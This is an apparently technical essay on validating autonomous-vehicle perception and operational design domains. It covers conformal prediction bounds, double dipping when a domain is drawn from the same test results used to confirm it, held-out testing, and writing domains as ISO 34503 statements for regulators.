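The guarantee is an average over new cases and over the calibration sets developers might have drawn, so the limit from any one set can miss the target. In *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) drew 1,000 calibration sets of 1,000 vehicle trajectories each, with a target of 90%. Only 55% of the sets produced a limit that reached the target. The shortfall is usually small with 1,000 examples per set, because the standard deviation between sets is about one percentage point. With 100 examples, the standard deviation is about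 three points.

A vehicle drives with one calibration set, so its developers should want the target to hold for that set. They can replace 1 − α in step 4 with

1 − α + √(ln(1/β) / 2n)

and the limit then reaches the target with confidence 1 − β over the draw of the calibration data. For 1,000 examples, a 90% target and 90% confidence, the level rises to 93.4%. This version needs independent examples from the same distribution as the new cases, a slightly stronger assumption than exchangeability.

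Developers can also make a conformal predictor decline, for example whenever its prediction set contains more than one label, but the coverage guarantee doesn't apply to the accepted inputs alone. If 5% of all sets omit the true label and the vehicle acts on 80% of the sets, up to 6.25% of those it acts on could omit the true label.

### Controlling the error rate directly

Conformal risk control replaces "the set misses the truth" with any bounded loss that can only rise as the threshold loosens. For the pedestrian detector, the loss could be 1 if it accepts a frame and gets it wrong, and 0 otherwise. The developers choose the loosest threshold for which

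(total loss on the calibration frames + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With a limit of 1%, they could accept 900 of the 1,000 frames, since (9 + 1)/1,001 is just under 1%. The method guarantees that the expected loss on a new exchangeable frame, meaning the share of all frames that the detector both accepts and gets wrong, is at most 1% when averaged over calibration sets. A 1% share of all frames is about 1.1% of the accepted ones.

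Conformal risk control cannot directly limit the error rate among accepted frames, because that rate may rise or fall as the threshold loosens, but Learn then Test can. For each candidate threshold, it tests the hypothesis that the true error rate is above the limit, and it keeps the thresholds for which it can reject this hypothesis after correcting for the number of tests. In the example with a 2% limit, it keeps thresholds whose corrected bounds are below 2%, so the developers could accept 800 frames but not 900. If the frames are independent and come from the same distribution as future ones, there is at least a 95% probability that every threshold kept has a true error rate within the limit.

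Instead of applying the Bonferroni correction, developers can test the thresholds in an order fixed beforehand, for example from strictest to loosest, and stop at the first failure. Each test may then use the full 5%. The uncorrected bound for 900 frames is 1.7%, so the detector could accept 900 if every stricter threshold also passed. But a very strict first threshold may leave too few frames to pass the test, which would end the procedure.

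### Ninety-five per cent on average

Suppose a tenth of driving takes place at night, and the conformal sets contain the truth 99% of the time by day and 59% of the time at night. The average is

0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 59% = 95%

so the guarantee holds, although the sets are wrong in 41% of cases at night. No method can guarantee useful sets for every individual input without assumptions about the data, as Long and colleagues note in their review of earlier work. Developers can still get guarantees for chosen groups.

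The group-conditional version calculates a separate limit for each group, such as day and night. Each group needs enough calibration data of its own, so fine divisions can leave too little data per group, as with small cells. The vehicle must also know which group it is in. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, 2026) calibrated the margins around detected objects separately for each class. Because a detector may be unsure whether it sees a cyclist or a pedestrian, the method first found a set of plausible classes and then used the widest margin among them. The average overlap between the enlarged boxes and the true ones fell from 75% to 68% with fixed margins.

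Weighted conformal prediction handles a known change in how often conditions occur. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) uses it to estimate limits for deployment. The method weights each calibration example by the frequency of its conditions in use divided by their frequency in calibration. If night driving rises from 10% in calibration to 50% in use, night examples get a weight of 5 and day examples about 0.56. The uneven weights make 1,000 examples about as informative as 360 equally weighted ones. Weighting can't cover conditions missing from the calibration data, and it fails if the same conditions now produce different errors. The result is still an average over the new mix of conditions.

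Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the permitted share of misses, α, as the vehicle drives:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ)

Here missₜ is 1 if the last set missed the truth and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With a target miss rate of 5%, each miss widens the next set by as much as 19 successes narrow it. The long-run share of misses approaches the target even if conditions keep changing, but the sets widen only after a miss. The vehicle must also learn the truth soon after each prediction. It can check a predicted trajectory a few seconds later, but it may never find out about a pedestrian it failed to detect.

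### Set sizes in driving

Ries and colleagues added margins around a detector's boxes on three driving datasets. They allowed 10% misses for each of a box's four coordinates, so the guarantee for the whole box was only 60%. The enlarged box contained the whole object in 69–75% of cases. Varying the margins with the detector's estimated uncertainty raised the overlap with the true boxes from 75% to 80% on KITTI, but the enlarged boxes then contained slightly fewer whole objects. Also on KITTI, sets of possible classes with a 99% chance of including the right one held 1.8 classes on average with one method and 3.5 with another. The researchers did not run the combined class-and-box procedure on the other two datasets, because greater uncertainty about the class would have made the sets too large.

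They present one of those datasets, CODA, as a test under distribution shift because the detector was trained on different data. But they also calibrated on CODA, so the result supports recalibrating in a new place and does not show that the old limits would have worked there.

Adding a margin to boxes doesn't help when the detector has output no box for an object, so *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) calibrates the detector's confidence threshold first, then the box margins and class sets. It warns that many choices of loss and matching rule produce much larger prediction sets.

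For trajectory prediction, Long and colleagues used nearly 50,000 recorded trajectories and a simple predictor that assumes constant speed and heading. For predictions six seconds ahead, circles that reliably met the 90% coverage target had a radius of about 25–27 m. A circle that large covers every lane of most roads, so a planner could do little with it. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) also reports coverage close to its 95% target after calibration, with larger regions for predictions further ahead. Coverage close to the target mostly confirms that the calibration worked, but the region must also be small enough for the vehicle to use.

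Lee, Han and Chung (2026), in *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control*, used conformal prediction to limit how hard a car may accelerate behind another. The limit depends on how hard the lead car might brake:

| Method | Assumed braking of the lead car | Simulated trials that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| Average guarantee | 1.56 m/s² | 52.23% |
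| Guarantee for the calibration set used | 2.10 m/s² | 99.97% |
| Worst case | 8 m/s² | not reported |

At least 85% of trials had to meet the target. A small increase in assumed braking was enough, and it left the car far more freedom than assuming the worst case would. But the target was weak, because it only required the car to keep its safety margin with 80% probability over ten steps of 0.01 s, or a tenth of a second. The simulation also drew the lead car's acceleration independently at every step. A real driver who brakes at 6 m/s² keeps braking, so the assumption of 2.10 m/s² would be wrong for hundreds of steps in a row. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover such dependence over time.

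### Correlated frames and new places

The similarity of frames from the same drive is a problem here, as it was for the binomial bound. If developers calibrate on frames from 20 drives, the frames from a new drive resemble each other more than they resemble the calibration frames, so the new and calibration frames are not exchangeable.

The remedy is again to count drives instead of frames. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) gives each trajectory a single score. A team could similarly score each drive by its worst frame, so that the limit covers an entire new drive. A 95% target then requires at least 19 drives.

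New places break exchangeability too, although the harm varies. When Long and colleagues calibrated the trajectory predictor, which ignores the appearance of the road, in Boston and tested it in Singapore, the 90th percentile of its error barely changed (23.9 m against 23.7 m). In a separate test of an image classifier with a 90% target, coverage fell to 87% with the mildest image noise and to 50% with the heaviest. Long and colleagues also tried methods that widen the prediction sets to allow for a change whose size developers have to guess in advance. These worked for mild changes, but no fixed allowance was enough for the heaviest noise.

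*Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) describes how a planner that uses conformal sets changes the behaviour of the road users around it, so the data it was calibrated on no longer match that behaviour. For example, if wider sets make the car leave larger gaps, other drivers may cut in more often. The paper proposes collecting new trajectories after each change and recalibrating until the behaviour settles.

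### One frame and the whole trip

Declining a frame rejects one output and does not necessarily mean that conditions have changed and the vehicle has left its operating domain. As with missed detections, long runs of declined frames matter more than scattered ones. If a detector declines every frame for two consecutive seconds out of every ten, it still accepts 80% of frames, but a car at 50 km/h travels 28 m without a usable detection during each run.

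When a vehicle declines to act on a frame, it should usually make only a local adjustment. It can rely on its lidar, carry earlier detections forward or slow down, as long as it treats the declined area as unknown, not empty. In *Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty*, Pohland and Tomlin (2024) tested several responses on a simulated lunar vehicle that met astronauts and equipment absent from its training images. One planner scored the whole image, and backed up and turned when the score was low. Another scored each region and discarded only the paths that crossed unfamiliar ones. Using these scores greatly reduced collisions with unfamiliar obstacles, and the regional scores were particularly useful for reaching the goal efficiently. On a public road, backing up because of one bad frame could cause a crash.

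Developers need a separate rule for when repeated declines should count as leaving the domain and trigger the fallback. They can also use declines to define the domain, by measuring how often in each condition the vehicle goes without an accepted frame for longer than it can safely bridge. They cannot calculate this from the acceptance rate alone, because consecutive frames are very similar. If the detector accepted 30% of frames on rainy nights and each decision were independent, it would decline ten frames in a row only 2.8% of the time. The real figure is probably much higher, and developers can find it only by counting the gaps in complete drives.

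## Checking a domain that was drawn from the system's own test results

Developers who define a domain as the conditions where their vehicle did well may then cite the same results as proof that the domain is safe. Critics call this circular, which covers two separate objections. The statistical objection is that the domain includes conditions where the vehicle did well only by luck. The normative objection is that a developer can shrink the domain until any system passes, so passing means little. Developers can address the statistical objection with new test data, but not the normative one.

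### Thirteen lucky conditions

Suppose developers run 100 independent tests in each of 100 conditions, and the vehicle's true failure rate is 2% in every condition. The chance of seeing no failures in a given condition is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%, so about 13 conditions will have no failures. The developers define the domain as those 13 conditions and pool the results. With no failures in 1,300 tests, the exact binomial bound puts the failure rate below 0.23%. But if they ran 1,300 new tests in the same conditions, they should expect 26 failures.

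The developers chose these 1,300 tests because they had no failures. The bound is calculated as if the developers would have reported them whatever the outcome, so it is too low by a factor of almost nine.

Even if a separate 95% upper bound is calculated for each condition, the bounds can all be too low in a domain that includes only conditions with no observed failures. No failures in 100 tests gives a bound of about 3%, which is correct if the true failure rate is 2% but too low if it is 4%. If the vehicle fails 4% of the time in each of 100 conditions, one or two conditions can still be expected to show no failures (100 × 0.96¹⁰⁰ = 1.7). The domain would then contain only those one or two conditions, and their bounds would be too low even though the bounds for the other 98 or so are correct.

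Statisticians call this double dipping. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated it with regression trees, which divide data into regions with similar outcomes. When the regions did not really differ, ordinary 90% confidence intervals for a region's average contained the true value only 36% of the time. They contained it 89% of the time when the differences were moderate and 91% when they were large.

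Using the same test results to choose the domain and to check it does less harm when failure rates differ greatly between conditions and the selection rule is not too strict. Suppose the vehicle fails 0.1% of the time in 50 conditions and 10% of the time in another 50. A rule that keeps any condition with at most two failures in 100 tests will keep nearly all the good conditions and almost none of the bad ones. The developers would then see about five failures in the roughly 5,000 tests of the conditions they kept, which gives an upper bound of 0.21%, well above the true rate of about 0.1%.

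A reviewer can get a rough idea of which case applies by also looking at the excluded conditions. If the vehicle failed 200 of the 10,000 tests across all conditions, chance alone would produce about 13 conditions with no failures, so finding 13 is no evidence that the vehicle is more reliable in them.

### A domain validated by replaying its own data

The domain that Weng and colleagues draw in a space of speeds and distances is a published example of this problem. They discard every recorded state connected to a drive that ended in a collision and wrap a fitted shape around the rest. They then replay the same data in random order and count how many steps in a row, *N*, stay inside the shape. From this they calculate an upper bound on the probability of leaving it in one step:

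ε ≤ 1 − β^(1/N)

where β is the permitted chance of error, set to 0.001. This is the usual bound for *N* tests without a failure, and it suits a shape drawn from other data. But this shape already contains every state the researchers kept, so steps between those states stay inside by construction. Weng and colleagues justify the replay by assuming that the steps are independent draws from the same distribution. Even if they are, they are not independent of the shape, so the reported probabilities are probably too low. Drawing the shape from half the drives and counting steps in the other half would remove this problem.

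### New drives, new places and a fixed domain

An ordinary bound on the failure rate is valid again when it is computed from held-out data, which the developers did not use to train the model, draw the domain or set its thresholds. In the 100-condition example, 26 failures in 1,300 held-out tests would give an upper bound of about 2.8%, and the developers would learn that their earlier figure of 0.23% was much too low.

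Neufeld and colleagues point out that this remedy works no matter how the developers chose the region, even if they just browsed the results. The drawback is that the data used to draw the region no longer count as evidence. When developers split existing recordings, some regions may also have no held-out data, as happened in some of the simulated trees. Developers who can run new tests avoid this by running them inside the proposed domain.

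Developers should hold out whole drives rather than single frames. If they claim that the vehicle will work in new places, they should hold out whole places as well. A detector may do well at a junction on Tuesday because its developers tuned it on Monday's recordings of the same junction. However, it takes many held-out places to support a claim about new ones. If developers hold out five randomly chosen towns and the vehicle passes in all of them, it could still fail in up to 45% of similar towns, at 95% confidence.

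The developers must fix the domain before this final test, along with the software version, the limit, the number of tests and the rules for discarding a run. *Optimal Inference After Model Selection* (2014) explains why with the example of a clinical trial in which researchers pick the most promising subgroup of patients. If they repeated the trial, they might pick a completely different subgroup, so a confidence interval has no useful interpretation until they have settled on a subgroup.

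Fixing the number of tests in advance matters because developers can easily run more simulated tests. A run of 299 tests without a failure normally shows that the failure rate is below 1%. But if the developers restart the count after every failure, a vehicle that fails 2% of the time will also reach 299 eventually, after about 21,000 tests on average.

### Correcting the bound for the selection

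When new tests are impossible, developers must correct the bounds instead. Simultaneous bounds account for every condition the developers could have chosen. With 100 conditions, a Bonferroni correction reduces each bound's chance of being wrong from 5% to 0.05%. The developers can then choose any of the conditions.

Selective inference instead asks how surprising a result is among conditions that passed the selection rule. If the rule is to keep conditions with at most two failures in 100 tests, and a condition had *k* failures, the selective bound is the failure rate at which

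P(k or fewer failures | at most two failures) = 0.05

The three methods give very different bounds for the same result:

| Failures in 100 tests | Ordinary bound | Simultaneous bound | Selective bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 7.3% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 9.6% | 28% |
| 2 | 6.2% | 11.5% | 100% |

Two failures is the most a condition can have and still qualify, so among qualifying conditions that result provides no evidence of a low failure rate. A rule that accepts only conditions with no failures is worse, because every selected condition then has the same result whatever its true failure rate, and the selective bound is 100% for all of them. Neufeld and colleagues describe the same weakness for other kinds of data, where intervals can become infinitely wide when a region was barely selected.

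*Selective randomization inference for subgroup effects with continuous biomarkers* (2025) calls simultaneous bounds conservative because they cover every possible choice when the researchers need only one. They can also be least reliable when the wrong candidate is selected, which is when they matter most. In a simulation by Neufeld and colleagues where one candidate was better than the rest, Bonferroni intervals with a 90% target contained the selected candidate's true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when the wrong candidate was selected.

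Both corrections depend on good records of how the developers chose the region. A simultaneous bound must count every region they might have chosen. This is easy for a list of 100 conditions but hard for a tree that could have split anywhere. Selective inference needs an exact selection rule, so it doesn't suit developers who explored the results informally.

*Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) describes a newer method for medical trials that perturbs the results of all candidate subgroups together to correct the estimate for the one selected. If the candidates also came from the data, the paper claims the correction is exact only when that list is taken as given. This kind of resampling would not correct the estimates for the 13 lucky conditions, because reweighting 100 passes cannot produce a failure.

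Using new tests is simpler and usually requires less testing overall. Suppose the failure rate limit is 3% in each condition. With simultaneous bounds, each of the 100 conditions needs 250 tests without a failure, or 25,000 in total. If the developers first screen all 100 conditions with 100 tests each and then confirm the 13 best, they need to correct for only 13 conditions, and each needs 183 new tests without a failure, for a total of 12,379. But a condition with a true failure rate of 2% has only a 2.5% chance of passing all 183 tests, so confirming one that close to the limit takes a larger test that permits some failures.

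### Using the final test more than once

Suppose the 13 conditions fail their final test. The developers drop every condition with a new failure, which leaves one or two that are still perfect (13 × 0.13 = 1.7). If they now propose a domain made up of those conditions and cite the final test as held-out evidence, they repeat the original mistake on a smaller scale, because they used that test to choose the conditions.

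The safest rule is to use each test set once. If that costs too much, an independent tester can keep the data and tell the developers only whether the domain passed, so they can't tailor the next proposal to particular failures. The tester and developers can agree on a maximum of, say, three attempts and divide the 5% chance of error among the attempts. For a 1% limit on the failure rate, each proposed domain would then need 408 tests without a failure instead of 299. A later software update usually requires another test, so it raises the same problem.

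For an inferred domain, an independent tester should choose the final test cases, and preferably run them, because only checking the developers' calculations on the developers' data does not help. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, requires an independent assessor, but according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, the assessor can work for the developer and mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. Such an audit could establish that the developers used a test set twice, if they recorded doing so, but it would not produce new test results.

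### Can a developer shrink the domain until any system passes?

Even a perfect final test would not answer the objection that developers are wrong to draw the domain around the vehicle's strengths. A developer could exclude one junction, then school-run traffic, then roads covered in wet leaves, until the domain contains only the conditions the vehicle happens to handle well. Critics compare this to gerrymandering, in which politicians draw electoral districts to suit themselves.

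Weng and colleagues' results show how a smaller domain can make a vehicle look safer. They tested two simulated cars in 48 emergency-braking scenarios. One could brake at up to 9 m/s², while the other could brake at only 2 m/s² but kept a longer distance. The car with weaker brakes had the lower estimated probability of leaving its safe domain (4.9 against 13.0 in 10,000), but that domain covered 5.7% of the space of speeds and distances, compared with 19.6% for the other car. Weng and colleagues therefore caution against calling either car safer unless all the measures agree, including the size of the domain.

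The standards leave developers much freedom here. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) criticises UL 4600 for giving latitude to the people who write the safety case, because the standard defines "safe" as having acceptable risk as the safety case defines it. Underwriters Laboratories, which publishes UL 4600, confirms that the standard sets no pass/fail criteria and no acceptable level of risk. UL 4600 also does not require developers to specify the domain before testing, since ANSI, the US standards institute, says that the order of the standard's clauses implies no order of work. ISO 21448, which deals with hazards from a system's functional deficiencies, does not settle the matter either. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) considers it insufficient for Levels 3–5 and recommends adding UL 4600 and ISO 5083.

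Defenders reply that restricting a machine to conditions where it has been shown to work is ordinary engineering. Aircraft have flight envelopes that limit their speed, and these limits aren't considered cheating. A narrow domain can also be a starting point. Urgent Communications' *ODD collaboration needed for autonomous-vehicle safety* describes vehicles that "graduate" to more challenging domains as they improve.

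This reply is correct about safety inside the domain. If a shuttle passes a properly conducted final test on one quiet road at 10 km/h, it is safe there to the stated limit, however many other roads its developers rejected first. Also, not every system can pass, because each condition needs enough tests to support its own bound, and a vehicle that fails everywhere would have no domain.

The comparison with aircraft also supports the critics. Regulators set minimum capabilities that an aircraft maker can't avoid by specifying a smaller operating envelope. For example, US rules require large aeroplanes to be able to take off and land safely on a dry runway in a crosswind of at least 20 knots. UL 4600 lists many hazards to consider but sets no equivalent minimum.

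A narrow domain can also make a vehicle look safer than human drivers when it is not. Koopman (2023), in *How safe is safe enough for Autonomous Vehicles*, asks "compared to which driver, when, where?" Suppose people crash twice per million kilometres overall but only once in dry daylight. A vehicle that drives only in dry daylight and crashes 1.5 times per million kilometres has a lower crash rate than people do overall, but replacing people with it in those conditions would cause more crashes.

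### Exits and events the vehicle can't refuse

The more serious objection is that a smaller domain may make the whole trip more dangerous, because the vehicle leaves it more often. The total risk per hour is

total risk = risk inside the domain + exits per hour × risk per exit

Narrowing a vehicle's domain can make driving inside it safer but increase the total harm the vehicle causes, because the vehicle leaves the domain more often. A hypothetical vehicle with a wide domain causes harm inside it 10 times per 100,000 hours and leaves it once every 100 hours. After its developers exclude every difficult stretch of road, it causes harm inside the domain only once per 100,000 hours but leaves it twice an hour. If one exit in 10,000 causes harm, for instance because the vehicle stops in a live lane, the total rate of harm rises from 10.1 to 21 per 100,000 hours.

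Fraunhofer IKS's *Operational Design Domain* argues that a fallback can safely handle a reliably detected exit from the operating domain, for example by moving the vehicle to a nearby roadside parking lot and waiting for instructions. That is reasonable in a suburb with parking, but the risk per exit could be much higher in a tunnel or on a busy bridge, and developers need to measure it instead of assuming it is zero.

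The number of exits also depends more on the shape of the domain than on its size. Excluding all night driving may remove half the possible hours, but it causes one predictable exit a day, which the operator can avoid by ending service before dusk. Excluding 20 short shaded stretches might remove only 2% of a route but cause 20 exits on every trip.

An operator can't exclude events that it can't prevent, such as a child running into the road, an ambulance approaching or a police officer waving traffic down a side street. Writing "no emergency vehicles" into the domain changes only who appears to be at fault. Crowds are a borderline case because many are predictable. Validas' *Waymo fireworks and the limits of operational design domains* treats congestion involving Waymo at a San Francisco fireworks display as an unusual event that exposed the limits of these domains without causing harm.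 An operator could withdraw its vehicles before a scheduled display, but vehicles already nearby must still cope with a crowd that forms unexpectedly.

### A minimum domain

The critics would have a much weaker case if developers had to meet a minimum for both exits and events. The permitted exit rate follows from the formula for total risk:

maximum exits per hour = (limit on total risk − risk inside the domain) / risk per exit

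If the limit is 5 harmful events per 100,000 hours, the vehicle with the narrow domain may leave that domain at most 0.4 times an hour. It currently leaves five times as often, so its developers must enlarge the domain, make exits safer or give up the route. This approach is consistent with UL 4600, which strongly recommends adding up the risks of the whole system, according to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*.

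The minimum domain should also include everything that can reasonably be expected on the permitted roads at the permitted times and that neither the operator nor the vehicle can avoid. The vehicle must respond safely in every case, but it need not always continue its trip. This minimum differs between places, so it makes more sense to apply it to each service than to the vehicle model. HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) similarly separates approval of the vehicle type from approval of its deployment in the environment where it is expected to operate. For example, a shuttle that can't drive in rain might receive type approval and be approved for deployment on a desert campus, but not in Manchester.

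Such a minimum doesn't guarantee a useful service, because a company may still serve only the easiest streets. Whether it should serve more depends on public benefit, which failure rates don't measure. A city that wants wider service can make it a condition of the company's permit.

### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer of an inferred domain should ask the developers for the full test records, not just the results inside the final boundary, and then take these steps:

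1. Count the tests and failures in every condition, including the excluded ones. Calculate how many clean conditions chance would produce if the vehicle performed equally well everywhere.
2. Compare the dates on which the developers fixed the domain, software, limit and number of tests with the date of the first final test.
3. Trace each drive and place through training, drawing, threshold-setting and the final test. Reject any confirmation that reuses them.
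4. Ask how many domains the developers tried on the final test data, and what they learned after each failure.
5. Recalculate the bounds from whole drives, with a correction for selection if there are no held-out data.
6. Find out who chose the final test cases, who ran them and who could discard a result.
7. Compare the attributes with an outside list, such as the one by Koopman and Fratrik (2019), in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events*, who warn that no such list is likely to be complete.
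8. Ask for a reason for each exclusion other than a poor test result. An exclusion with no physical explanation may be chasing noise.
9. For each excluded event, ask who prevents it and what the vehicle does if it happens anyway.
10. Replay complete trips from the intended service to count the exits, then add their risk to the risk inside the domain.
11. Compare the vehicle with human drivers on the same roads in the same conditions.

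If the developers can't supply the excluded results or the number of attempts, the reviewer should treat the domain as a hypothesis and ask for a new final test.

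## Writing the inferred domain as a specification for regulators

An inferred domain may exist only as a fitted surface, a set of kernel widths or a tree with hundreds of branches, and a regulator can't approve it in that form. To decide whether a given road on a given evening is inside the domain, an official needs named attributes, limits with units and a list of exclusions. The official also needs a fixed version, because refitting a surrogate model after every batch of tests would move the boundary.

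Developers should write the specification for regulators before the final test. Putting the inferred domain's boundary into words slightly changes the region it encloses, and the held-out evidence has to apply to the domain that the regulator approves.

### Include, exclude and conditional statements

Under ISO 34503, developers can write an ODD as a series of short statements. An include statement lists permitted values of an attribute, an exclude statement lists forbidden ones, and a conditional statement applies only when other conditions hold. The pedestrian detector that failed only on rainy nights could have this domain, if its rain tests went up to 4 mm per hour:

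- Include time of day: day, night
- Include rainfall: 0 to 4 mm/h
- Conditional exclude: rainfall above 0 mm/h, when the time of day is night

The third statement is essential. Separate include statements permit every combination of their values, so the first two alone would allow rain at night.

*Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways to read such a list. A restrictive definition permits only what the list includes, while a permissive one permits everything the list doesn't exclude. In the example, snow is outside the domain if the definition is restrictive and inside it if the definition is permissive. An inferred domain should be restrictive, because its developers have no evidence about conditions they never tested.

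ISO 34503 relies on natural language and has no standard file format, which makes it hard to use in automated testing. ASAM's OpenODD project aims to provide a machine-readable format, but in 2025 Skoglund and colleagues still described it as forthcoming. They wrote their own version in Pkl, a configuration language developed by Apple. Their templates give each attribute a type, a permitted range and sometimes a default value. One template caps the speed limit at 30, and when they entered 31, the software rejected the file and identified the line with the error. The direction of travel has no default, so the file is incomplete until someone chooses left or right. The software can export a finished ODD to a test tool or draw it as a tree for a reviewer.

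These checks catch typing errors and missing entries, but they can't detect that a vehicle fails at a speed the template allows. Defaults can also put untested conditions into the domain. Lane width defaults to 2.7 m, for example, so a developer who never considered lane width would still declare one. In an inferred domain, any attribute that affects performance should have no default.

Skoglund and colleagues judge that they fully met five of their eight criteria and partly met the other three. Pkl has no built-in version history, and their files don't refer directly to the ISO attributes, so someone must check by hand that each parameter keeps its meaning. A regulator would also need a tool for comparing two ODDs to see what a new version had changed, but the paper leaves this to future work.

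### Fitting rules inside the learned region

Developers can turn a learned region into statements in four steps:

1. Fit a few readable rules that lie inside the region.
2. Measure how much the rules wrongly include and how much of the region they lose.
3. Remove any attribute that nobody can describe or sense, then repeat the measurement.
4. Attach evidence to each statement and fix the text.

Suppose tests show that a vehicle is reliable at up to 60 km/h in dry weather, and that this speed falls by 3 km/h for every extra millimetre of rain per hour. The heaviest rain in the tests was 10 mm/h, at which the vehicle is reliable at up to 30 km/h. The developers could write this region in several ways:

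| Written rule | Share of written domain outside the learned region | Share of learned region lost |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 60 km/h in all rain up to 10 mm/h | 25% | 0% |
| Up to 52.5 km/h in rain up to 5 mm/h, 37.5 km/h in heavier rain | 4% | 4% |
| Up to 30 km/h in all rain up to 10 mm/h | 0% | 33% |
| Up to 45 km/h in rain up to 5 mm/h, 30 km/h in heavier rain | 0% | 17% |
| Four steps of 2.5 mm/h, with limits of 52.5, 45, 37.5 and 30 km/h | 0% | 8% |

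The second rule matches the region about as closely as the last one, but it permits 52.5 km/h in rain of 5 mm/h, where the vehicle is reliable only up to 45 km/h. The last three rules are preferable because they lie entirely inside the region. Leaving out a reliable condition restricts the operator's service only until the developers write a finer rule, whereas including an unreliable one gives the vehicle official approval to drive in it.

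The loss in area may differ greatly from the loss in service. A single limit of 30 km/h excludes a third of the region, but if 95% of driving is in dry weather, that limit halves the vehicle's top speed almost all the time. Developers should therefore also replay recorded trips to see how much driving each rule would prevent.

Staying inside the region protects people only if the vehicle passed in each part of it, not just on average. The four-cell detector, for example, met its limit on average across its region but failed on rainy nights. A rule that permitted driving only on rainy nights would keep the vehicle inside that region, but only in the cell where the detector failed.

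In the third step, developers can drop an attribute only if they keep just the conditions that pass at every value of that attribute. Suppose the campus shuttle fails to detect people when it drives towards a low sun. If the written domain can't include the shuttle's heading, it must exclude low sun whichever way the shuttle is facing. Replacing an attribute with a related one sometimes excludes fewer conditions. For example, a vehicle that can't measure road temperature could exclude rain whenever the air is colder than 4°C, if tests support this limit.

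*First principles for the definition of the ODD* (2022), from France's transport infrastructure directorate (DGITM), requires the operating domain's limits to be measurable and observable. If the vehicle can't observe a limit, something outside the vehicle must, such as roadside equipment or a control centre. The written limit must also allow for sensor error. If a rain gauge can be wrong by 1 mm/h, a true limit of 5 mm/h must be written as a reading of 4 mm/h.

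The evidence for each statement should include the number of tests and failures, the upper bound, the software version, the split between simulated and real tests, and the sensor or person that checks the condition on the road. Skoglund and colleagues, drawing on the functional safety standard ISO 26262, also ask for a unique identifier, a status, an owner and links to the source of each requirement. Exclusions also need a reason, because "failed in tests", "never tested" and "not commercially useful" lead to different decisions when someone later proposes to include the condition.

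### From ten data clouds to five statements

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, translated test results into ISO 34503 statements and a figure for a safety case. They ran YOLOv5, a publicly available object detector, on 8,753 street images from the BDD100K dataset and recorded where it missed objects. Each image had labels for weather, scene and time of day, along with five measures of image quality, including brightness, contrast and clearness.

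They used 6,127 of the images to learn where the detector was unreliable. The learning method sorted the images into ten "data clouds", which are clusters with gradual edges. Each cloud has a prototype *p*, the average of its members, and an image with conditions *o* belongs to the cloud to the degree

μ(o) = 1 / (1 + ‖o − p‖² / σ²)

where σ describes the cloud's spread. Membership is 1 at the prototype and 0.5 at a distance of σ. A rule for each cloud then predicts whether the detector will miss something.

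The rules predicted reliable detection in eight clouds and misses in two. Salvi and colleagues combined the conditions of the eight reliable clouds into include statements and wrote a conditional exclusion for each of the others:

| Statement | Content |
|---|---|
| Include weather | Clear, snowy, overcast, partly cloudy |
| Include scene | City street, highway |
| Include time of day | Daytime, dawn or dusk, night |
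| Conditional exclude | Clear city street at night with brightness 18.167, contrast 2.18 and clearness 0.12 |
| Conditional exclude | Overcast city street in daytime with brightness 111.2, contrast 3.284 and clearness 0.48 |

A person can read this specification, and a reviewer can trace each exclusion to a group of images and inspect them. A decision tree with hundreds of branches would be much harder to review.

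The exclusions, however, name single sensor values. Read literally, the first excludes a brightness of 18.167 but not 18.2. The text omits the cloud's spread and the degree of membership at which the exclusion begins, so readers can't tell how far it extends. Excluding every image with a membership of at least 0.5 would cover everything within σ of the prototype. If the data supported it, a range for each measure, such as brightness below 25, would be easier to read.

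The labels on the first exclusion are also uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, an example image with almost the same three values (18.16, 2.18 and 0.12) is labelled as a clear highway in daytime. Night seems more likely, because the other excluded prototype is a daytime one with a brightness of 111.2. But a regulator would need to know whether the exclusion applies to city streets at night or to highways by day.

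The include statements, by contrast, cover too much. Four kinds of weather, two scenes and three times of day make 24 combinations, but there are only eight reliable prototypes, so at least 16 combinations have no reliable prototype of their own. Some of the images in the clouds may come from these combinations, but the specification doesn't include the number of tests or failures for any of them. The weather list also omits rain, which BDD100K labels, and the specification doesn't indicate whether the detector failed in rain or rain never became a prototype.

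Brightness and contrast are properties of the image rather than the road. A vehicle can measure them as it drives, but an operator can't look them up in a weather forecast beforehand. Salvi and colleagues call the three measures together "visibility", which most readers would expect to mean a distance in metres.

### Eighteen crashes an hour

The safety case deals with one hazard, which is a stopped car ahead that the detector misses. The vehicle travels at 40 km/h and processes ten images a second, so it moves 1.11 m per image. Salvi and colleagues assume that it meets a stopped car every 500 m, or 0.0022 times per image. In the eight retained clouds the rate of misses is 0.23185, and they assume that every missed car leads to a crash. Multiplying the three figures gives

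0.23185 × 0.0022 × 1 = 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ crashes per image

At this rate, the vehicle would crash about 18 times an hour, since it processes 36,000 images in that time. Counting stopped cars gives the same answer, because the vehicle would meet 80 an hour and miss 23% of them.

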